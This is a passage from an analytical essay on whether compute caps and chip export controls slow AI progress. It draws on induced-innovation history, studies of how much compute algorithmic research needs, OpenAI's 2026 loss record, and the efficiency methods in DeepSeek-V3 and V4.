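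The illustration leaves out staff and data. Acemoglu also analyses technology that multiplies one of two inputs. If doubling both inputs doubles output, and $\sigma$ is below 1, such technology lowers the marginal product of the input it multiplies only if

$$\frac{\text{spending on that input}}{\text{spending on the other input}}<\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so a laboratory that spends more on chips than on everything else combined would respond to a shortage by doing less to improve efficiency. Yet in the earlier example, which also set $\sigma$ at 0.5, a shortage of compute turned inventors towards saving compute. Scarcity can therefore increase the share of research that goes into saving compute while reducing the total amount of that research.

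### British cotton during the American Civil War

The best historical test comes from the cotton industry. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and British textile output eventually fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had small seeds that clung to the fibres. American gins, which remove the seeds, tended to cut Indian fibres to pieces.

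In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) used British patent records from 1855 to 1876 to see how inventors responded. He sorted patents for preparing and spinning fibres into 22 categories. Three of them covered machines that dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, opening and beating machines, and carding machines that removed dirt. He used the other 19 as a comparison group and looked at how patenting in each group changed before, during and after the war.

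Patents in the three categories roughly tripled relative to the comparison group during the war. Their share of all patents rose from 4–6% to over 15%, peaked in 1863 and fell back to 6% by 1867. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed as large an increase. Because there were only 22 categories, he also ran a much more cautious test, which the result narrowly passed. The number of patents that owners later paid to renew rose by a similar factor, but this result failed the cautious test.

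Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had sold no gins before the war, went through four designs in four years. The inventions seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16 to 18% by 1866–68, while waste from other cotton hardly changed.

This is strong evidence that a supply shock can change the direction of invention. When American cotton became scarce, inventors mostly improved machines for the cotton that had become relatively abundant, contrary to what Hicks would lead people to expect. Acemoglu's theory predicts this if the two kinds of cotton were good substitutes, and existing estimates, though not very precise, put their elasticity of substitution at about 2 or higher. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to Nvidia's chips might likewise work on making Huawei's chips usable instead of on training with fewer operations.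 That work would be a response to scarcity, but it wouldn't improve algorithmic efficiency.

Hanlon's main comparison can't show how much invention increased in total. If an engineer switched from improving spindles to improving gins, the gap between the groups would widen without any additional invention. Patents for preparing and spinning fibres rose substantially as a whole, while patents for weaving and finishing, and for everything outside textiles, did not. Invention in preparation and spinning therefore probably increased. But if the 19 other categories had held steady, the growth of the three from 5 to 15% of the total would have raised the total by only about 12%. Some of the extra inventors may also have come from other industries, where their absence would have been hard to notice.

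### Energy prices after 1973

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (working paper 1999, journal article 2002), Popp studied how patenting responded to the oil shocks. Using American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat, he related each technology's share of all patent applications to the price of energy. He also estimated how useful existing knowledge was in each field from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

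A 10% rise in energy prices went with a rise of about 1.3% in energy technologies' share of patents in the same year, and a further 4.6% in the next. But changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge had a larger effect, altering patenting by about 6.8% in a typical year, compared with about 3.4% for changes in energy prices. Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, several years before energy prices did. Popp attributes this to the easier discoveries running out.

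Patents for new energy sources jumped as soon as energy prices rose, and Popp thinks inventors were partly drawing on existing ideas. Laboratories short of compute could do the same with published methods that nobody had bothered to use while chips were plentiful. Their efficiency would improve quickly at first, then more slowly once they had used the best of these methods.

Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so his results are also about the direction of invention. Total American patent applications in his data fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985, a period that included both oil shocks. Energy patents could therefore take a larger share even as the total shrank. The decline doesn't show that expensive energy reduced invention, because many things affect the number of patents, including changes in how willing companies are to apply for them.

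In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins separated the direction of innovation from its overall rate more directly. They took prices and specifications from Sears catalogues for 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They used these to estimate how the cost of building a model with a given capacity and energy use changed over time. They treated a fall in the cost of every kind of model as an increase in the overall rate of innovation, and a fall in the cost of efficient models relative to wasteful ones as a change in its direction.

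Energy prices had no effect on the overall rate of innovation. They affected the direction of innovation for some products but not others, and changed which of the feasible models manufacturers chose to sell. In an earlier version of the study, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) associated a quarter to a half of the improvement in energy efficiency over two decades with rising energy prices. Much of the rest would apparently have happened anyway. It is similarly hard to tell how much progress in AI algorithms is due to chip restrictions, because algorithms were improving quickly before the restrictions began.

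Wartime aircraft production seems to be better evidence that scarcity can increase total invention. Clancy, in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, describes research by Ilzetzki on American aircraft factories in the Second World War. After 1943 the factories kept producing more planes even though their workforce and equipment had almost stopped growing, and those closest to full capacity improved their productivity most when new orders came in. But the war also created an enormous market for their planes, and chip controls don't create one for AI laboratories. Many of the factories' improvements, such as production lines, came from other industries.

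### Direction, total and scale

People who say that scarcity breeds innovation may mean that it changes what researchers invent, that it makes them invent more, or that it leads them to methods that would also be best for a laboratory with plenty of compute. The cotton and energy studies support the first claim. They provide much less evidence on whether scarcity increases the total amount of invention, and none on whether the resulting methods work at large scale.

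To test whether a compute limit changes the direction of invention, researchers would have to compare what restricted and unrestricted laboratories worked on before and after the limit. An efficient model from a restricted laboratory isn't enough evidence, because all laboratories want to save compute and the best methods spread quickly. The comparison should also distinguish algorithms that need fewer operations from software that makes weaker chips usable.

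A cap could become less effective even if the total amount of invention stayed the same, because research could change direction. For example, a laboratory could move researchers from new products to efficiency. In the earlier example of a three-year cap, algorithms improve threefold a year, so effective compute rises to 27. If the shift made algorithms improve fourfold a year, effective compute would rise to 64. Without the cap it would have reached 1,728, so even a large shift would offset only a small part of the cap's effect.

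Testing the claim about the total requires a measure that also counts the research laboratories gave up. Ideally, it would compare overall progress at similar laboratories, some of which lost compute for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Counting papers on efficiency would be misleading for the same reason that counting gin patents is. Scarcity also creates a direct obstacle that cotton inventors mostly didn't face, because AI researchers need compute to test their ideas.

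Theory gives reasons to doubt that methods developed under scarcity will be the best at large scale. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, discusses an argument by Atkinson and Stiglitz that progress mainly improves the techniques people already use and similar ones. Better hand tools, for example, do little for a farm with tractors. Acemoglu also reports the more general result that when an input becomes scarce, technology changes in ways that lower that input's marginal product. A laboratory adapting to a chip shortage would therefore tend to choose methods that benefit less from an extra chip than those it would have chosen if chips were plentiful.

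This tendency can have exceptions. A method that halves the operations needed for every training run, for example, is useful to everyone. Researchers can check a method by training models with and without it at several sizes and measuring the compute-equivalent gain at each. If it cuts the compute needed threefold at both $10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, it works equally well over that range. If the gain shrinks to 1.2-fold at the larger size, the method mostly benefits small laboratories. Some innovations help only at large scale. A laboratory short of chips rarely has enough compute for the largest of these tests, so the evidence will have to come mostly from compute-rich laboratories that try its methods.

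## How much compute the invention of better algorithms needs

Researchers usually find better algorithms by training models, so a limit on compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that would make the limit less effective. Studies from 2025 disagree about how much. Two conclude that useful methods would keep arriving even under tight limits, while another concludes that progress might slow substantially. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a method can take little compute to invent but offer little benefit outside an enormous training run.

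### Compute-equivalent gain

An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old training method needs $9\times10^{22}$ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs $3\times10^{22}$, the gain is 3. The gain may vary with the size of the run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of compute, $f(C)$. If the old method uses $C$ FLOP, the new one matches it with $C/f(C)$.

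In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. The earlier worked examples used that threefold rate. Later estimates are mostly lower. Whitfill argued in 2025 that larger models tended to look more efficient, and that correcting for this might cut Ho's total about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho's total averages about 2.5-fold a year over the same eleven years, so the yearly rates differ less than the totals do.

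### The cost of inventing a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both leading open models when they came out. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper and recorded how fast the hardware was.

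Some of the most important innovations took very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat all of its experiments in under four hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and engineers can test them without training a whole model. Innovations of this kind can still need a lot of hardware at once. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a way to divide a model's memory among many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

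Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap. About half would have if total operations couldn't exceed the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took several thousand times less compute than the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. About half would also have fitted under a hardware cap of eight H100s. Eight H100s could repeat GPT-2's training in about a week and do about $10^{23}$ FLOP in a year, so patient researchers could do much more under the hardware cap than under the cap on operations.

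Innovations have been taking more compute to develop. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware used to develop innovations grew about 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than the computing power that a dollar buys, so researchers were spending more money as well as getting cheaper compute. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use significant compute will need $10^{24}$ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

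The compute needed for algorithmic research has grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a typical innovation grows 2.5-fold, the innovation's compute as a share of the largest run's falls about tenfold every five years. A cap set just below the frontier would then interfere very little with the experiments in published papers.

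Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety, so he isn't arguing for faster development. His analysis, however, leaves out failed experiments, which papers usually don't report and he had no way to count. It also leaves out most of the later work to check that a method still helped in much larger models, and everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish.

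Unreported failures matter more for limits on a laboratory's total compute than for caps on single training runs. Suppose researchers try 30 ideas for each one that works, and each attempt takes $10^{20}$ FLOP. Together the attempts use $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-2, though each run is far smaller. A cap on the size of a run would allow all 30 attempts. A monthly budget for the whole laboratory might allow only some of them, and so might an export control, which reduces the laboratory's supply of chips. Barnett's evidence is therefore much stronger for a cap on training runs than for export controls.

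His figures also don't show the least compute researchers could have used. People with plenty of chips have little reason to stop an experiment early or run it on a smaller model, though they probably would under a cap. This makes the estimate too high, while the missing failures make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Barnett also counts every innovation equally, but half of them might account for nearly all of the progress or hardly any of it, depending on which half.

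### Gains that grow with the size of the run

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether their gains depend on the amount of compute used in training. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains in small and large training runs. They include layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position in a text. Compute-dependent innovations help a lot in large runs but do little in small ones, or even make them worse. The paper puts the Transformer in this group, with a gain of 20 to 50 times based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper.

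They tested the distinction with nanoGPT, a small open program for training language models, at two model sizes. Compute-independent changes together gave gains of up to 3.5 times. Compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. Their benefits may appear at larger scales, but the experiment stopped before any appeared, so the result is also consistent with methods that never help. The result for the compute-independent changes is more solid and shows that a laboratory with very little compute can still get a useful improvement from better algorithms.

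Gundlach and colleagues also worked with small models but measured how the gains changed with scale. They first removed improvements from a modern Transformer one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the Transformer, predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold over an older design, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Multiplying published gains together can therefore make algorithmic progress look much faster than it was.

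The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, reversing several later improvements to the Transformer put it at about the same disadvantage at every size. These improvements, together with others that don't depend on scale, gave less than a tenfold gain in total.

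A gain grows with scale when the new method's loss falls more steeply as compute increases. If reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on $C$. If $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.10$, the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a method that is 8 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP is about 200 times as efficient at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

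Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate in this way to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers is then worth 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold comes from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data equally, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Improvements that don't depend on scale contribute 2.6-fold. Because the gains multiply, the share that depends on scale has to be worked out in logarithms:

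$$\frac{\ln(352\times3.7)}{\ln 3{,}360}\approx 0.88.$$

These two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

The extrapolation is long, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, reducing the difference between them by 25% lowers the gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP from 200-fold to 90-fold, and increasing it by 25% raises the gain to 450-fold. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if someone spent years tuning them, as people have with Transformers. The 88% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, which the researchers saw in their own runs.

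### Why a cap would slow measured progress

As training runs grow, old inventions become more valuable even if nobody improves them. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that keeps using the same modern Transformer design but increases its training compute at the historical rate. The design's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises about 63% a year, so anyone who used LSTMs as the baseline would record rapid algorithmic progress from an unchanged design. With a simpler Transformer as the baseline, they would record no progress.

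A cap on the size of training runs would immediately stop the growth in efficiency gains that comes from making runs larger. Methods already in use would keep the gain they had at the cap, and only new methods could raise efficiency further. Measured progress would slow even if researchers kept inventing methods at the same pace. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of the earlier rate came from growing runs and on how often analysts change the baseline.

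Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the slowdown would be small by the measure AI companies probably use. He suspects that they compare each new model with the previous one, which leaves little time for compute to grow. In his invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead tests the 2026 algorithms at $10^{25}$ FLOP, the old ones need $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match them, a gain of 2.5. Under a cap, the slower rate would apply, but 2.5-fold a year is still fast. No company has published this comparison for its own models, though it would be very useful to anyone designing a cap.

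Better training data is another reason to expect progress to continue. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using many combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, in tiny runs of a fixed size. This is hard to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at threefold at most, and leave it out of their total because they consider it too uncertain. Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and better-chosen data may improve those scores more than it improves general text prediction. But developers sell models for what they can do, so test scores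 are at least as relevant as loss.

The studies also disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of text. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about sevenfold and expect the largest benefits in runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than the 88% figure suggests.

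### Cheap to invent, expensive to use

Barnett measures how much compute it takes to invent an algorithm, and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much the algorithm helps developers with different amounts of compute. The Transformer fits both sets of results. Researchers invented it with less compute than a university laboratory can now rent for an afternoon, and even Barnett's tightest caps would have allowed it. But under those caps it would have been a useful improvement on LSTMs, not an improvement by a factor of several hundred.

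The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is a better example of an invention that a cap might have prevented. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's 2020 rule partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. The two rules give almost the same results within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and diverge only in larger runs. Under a tight cap, researchers might not have noticed the mistake, but it would have made very little difference until the cap ended.

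Gundlach and colleagues think some methods might look harmful at small scale but help at large scale, in which case researchers under a cap would discard them. Other methods still work very well at larger scale. A public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible produced the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model during training, and Moonshot later used it for its much larger Kimi K2. A cap would probably let researchers find most methods like Muon but make it much harder to recognise those that work only in huge runs.

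Methods whose gains grow with scale can also enlarge the jump when a cap ends. In the earlier example of a three-year cap, developers could increase their largest runs about 16-fold as soon as it was lifted. If the gains from methods they discovered during those years grow as $C^{0.2}$, the larger runs make these methods another 1.7 times as efficient, and effective compute jumps about 27-fold. Developers could partly foresee this by plotting results from several runs below the cap. If they had discarded such methods, the extra gain would come later, after they had worked at the larger scale for a while.

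### Experiments and final training runs

Laboratories use compute for many experiments as well as for the final training run that produces a model. They seldom publish the split, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute goes to work that never appears in papers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its research compute in the previous year for experiments and other development work, and only a minority for the final training runs of models it released.

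The split of compute between final training runs and experiments determines how much a limit slows research. A laboratory with 100 units of compute might use 30 for final runs and 70 for experiments. If a cap on run size cuts the final runs to 5 units, the laboratory can move the other 25 to experiments, which then get 36% more compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, research goes about 17% faster. A cap on training runs could therefore speed up the search for better algorithms, although it would prevent the largest tests.

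An export control that takes away half of the laboratory's chips slows research instead. If the laboratory keeps its final runs at 30 units to stay competitive, experiments drop from 70 units to 20 and research slows by almost half. If it halves both final runs and experiments, research slows by about 29%. All of this assumes that the number of researchers stays the same.

More research labour, especially from AI systems, might make up for some of the lost compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents any large speed-up, though he thinks the shortage could become the main constraint later. Anthropic's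 compute was also growing during this period, so its speed-up is weaker evidence about what a laboratory with fixed compute could achieve.

### The fall in pre-training loss in 2026

OpenAI published an unusually direct record of pre-training progress in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, whose logarithm is the loss. OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is like narrowing the choice of the next piece of code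 from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The speedup ranges from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report. Under an ordinary scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

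Much of the break may be OpenAI catching up after a bad period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better on this measure. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model behind the break, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4, in March 2023, and the model at 0.76. If that model dates from autumn 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate but little more than a quarter of the later one.

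On this account, the break was an overhang within one company. Technical trouble held back large runs, roughly as a cap would have, while chips and methods accumulated, and OpenAI then quickly recovered much of the lost progress. The case supports the catch-up model better than anything in Heninger's search through other technologies. It is an imperfect test because OpenAI was free to attempt large runs throughout, and it released the larger GPT-4.5 in 2025.

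Anthropic's record suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. A stall at OpenAI can explain why its change was sharper, but it can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic.

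The measurement may also exaggerate the break. OpenAI used a small amount of text, and GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which can affect the score. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has questioned the shape of the curve and pointed out that recent training has focused more on code. The focus on code may not matter much, because *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports similar results for open models with code, web text and a mixture.

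### How quickly a fixed cap would erode now

Only progress that doesn't need larger runs erodes a fixed cap, but OpenAI's loss record combines it with progress that does. Suppose loss starts at 0.9, all of it reducible, and falls as a power of effective compute, with the exponent of 0.05 used in the earlier examples. Reducing loss by 0.156 then takes a 45-fold increase in effective compute, or a 6.7-fold increase if the exponent is 0.1, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured in their small models. The table divides each of these increases by possible growth in the size of OpenAI's runs over the year.

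| Growth in run size over the year | Left for algorithms and data, exponent 0.05 | Left for algorithms and data, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Twofold | 22-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fourfold | 11-fold | 1.7-fold |

Assuming fourfold growth, a capped run could match one ten times larger in about 11 months under the faster estimate and in more than four years under the slower one, compared with 2.1 years at the old threefold rate. The acceleration could therefore mean that a fixed cap would now stop being effective much sooner, or that OpenAI mostly used more compute and a cap would last longer than the earlier examples suggested. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

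If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up its backlog of methods. The company expects otherwise, and Pachocki's post raises the possibility of many fundamental advances in pre-training in quick succession, as soon as 2027. A government that set a cap now would have to plan for both outcomes, perhaps by reviewing the cap every few months at first rather than every few years.

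Capabilities can also improve without any fall in loss. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The reverse can also happen. METR found no break in trend in early 2026 in two indexes that combine many tests of capability, and suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. The sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming capable seven times faster.

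Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov estimated that newer models gained 6.9 points a year over older ones with the same loss. The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress would continue at about 52% of its usual rate if pre-training stopped improving (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). The share might be different at the leading closed laboratories, and it might rise if a limit on pre-training pushed more researchers into reinforcement learning. A compute cap that counts reinforcement learning, as the EU and California thresholds do, would restrict some of this work. It wouldn't restrict better training tasks or better ways to score a model's attempts, which can improve a model without a longer run.

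## What Chinese laboratories achieved under chip controls

Chinese laboratories have come within months of the American frontier using roughly a tenth of the training compute. This is the best-known evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient, but laboratories under export controls may save compute for the same reasons as any other laboratory. Three checks can help show whether the controls led to a particular method: what the method saves, whether the controls made that resource scarce, and whether the method is older than the first AI chip controls of October 2022.

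### Four methods in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after training it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained it.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. For each token, a router gives expert $i$ a score $s_i$, adds a correction $b_i$, and picks the eight experts with the highest $s_i+b_i$. After every training step, the software lowers $b_i$ slightly if that expert received too many tokens and raises it slightly if it received too few. Without some such correction, the router would send most tokens to a few experts.

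DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic, which Nvidia had not slowed down on the H800. The controls made arithmetic scarce only by limiting how many chips DeepSeek could use. The company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, citing "policy and regulatory constraints". Arithmetic is expensive for every laboratory, though, and Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models by 2017. The design also puts more load on the links between chips, the H800's real weakness, because tokens have to travel across them to reach their experts. A laboratory responding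 only to slow links would have had a reason to avoid the design.

The second method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. When a model writes, it keeps two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with the length of the text. V3 compresses its internal representation $h_t$ of each token into a much shorter list $c_t$:

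$$c_t=W_{\text{down}}\,h_t,\qquad k_t=W_K\,c_t,\qquad v_t=W_V\,c_t.$$

The model stores $c_t$ and a little information about position, and recovers the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ from them. This cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

The H800 kept the H100's memory, so the controls hadn't created the scarcity of memory. American controls on high-bandwidth memory began only in December 2024, and DeepSeek had used MLA in V2 earlier that year. Other developers were shrinking the cache too. In 2019, Google had published a method in which parts of a model share keys and values.

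The third method is to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles a chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory the numbers take up. 8-bit numbers cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek gave every small group of numbers its own scale, moved running totals to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 additions, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

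The H800 was also as good as the H100 for 8-bit training. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the problem with running totals affects that whole generation. Researchers had published work on low-precision training since 2017, and Nvidia already sold software for 8-bit training, but DeepSeek was the first to show that it worked in an open model of this size. The export rules gave no particular reason to use 8-bit arithmetic and didn't discourage it, because a chip gets the same processing score for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed.

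The fourth method deals with slow links between servers. V3's experts were spread over eight servers, and moving tokens between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of data into the model from both ends and lets chips calculate on one batch while they exchange data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then carry it to the right chips.

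The four-server limit was at most partly a response to the controls, because it would have been even more useful on the unrestricted H100. The worst delays were on the network between servers, which buyers of H100s also had to use. Nvidia had more than halved the speed of the links inside each H800 server, but they were still about four times as fast as that network, compared with about nine times for the H100's. The clearest adaptation to the H800 was DeepSeek's decision not to split individual layers across chips during training.

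| Method | What it saves | Did the controls make this scarce? | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Partly, by limiting the number of chips | 2017 |
| MLA | Memory and memory bandwidth | Not when DeepSeek developed it | MLA is from 2024; related methods date from 2019 |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic, memory and data traffic | Partly, by limiting the number of chips | Low-precision training from 2017 |
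| DualPipe and limited routing | Time spent waiting for data | Yes inside servers, no between them | DualPipe is from 2024; simpler schedules date from 2018 |

All four methods therefore build on work from before the controls, although MLA and DualPipe themselves came later. DeepSeek improved on that work and made the methods work together, which is hard. The dates in the table don't show this contribution.

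### What 2.788 million GPU-hours leaves out

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens used 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model can handle used 119,000, and post-training used 5,000. At an assumed rent of \$2 per GPU-hour, this comes to \$5.576 million, which people often mistook for the whole cost of developing the model.

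The number is believable. Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at $3.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Dividing this by the pre-training time gives

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{24}}{2.664\times10^{6}\times3{,}600}\approx3.5\times10^{14}$$

operations per second for each chip. That is about 35% of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and half that share of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek got fairly ordinary use out of its chips, so the bill was low mainly because V3 needed few operations.

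The figure covers only the official training of V3 and, DeepSeek says, excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and doesn't appear to include the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned to reason, which may help explain why post-training took so little time. If experiments took 70% of DeepSeek's compute, as in the earlier illustration of a laboratory's budget, the total would be about 9.3 million GPU-hours, or \$19 million in rent. A laboratory that bought its chips would also have to pay for the whole cluster, even if one run used it for only a few weeks.

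### From sparse attention to V4.1

DeepSeek's later work focused on long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used sparse attention, in which a small part of the model that uses little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those with the highest scores.

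*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds compression of earlier tokens. Some layers merge groups of these tokens into single entries and then select the most relevant entries. Other layers compress much more heavily and use all the resulting entries. Recent tokens stay uncompressed because they usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and needs a tenth of the cache.

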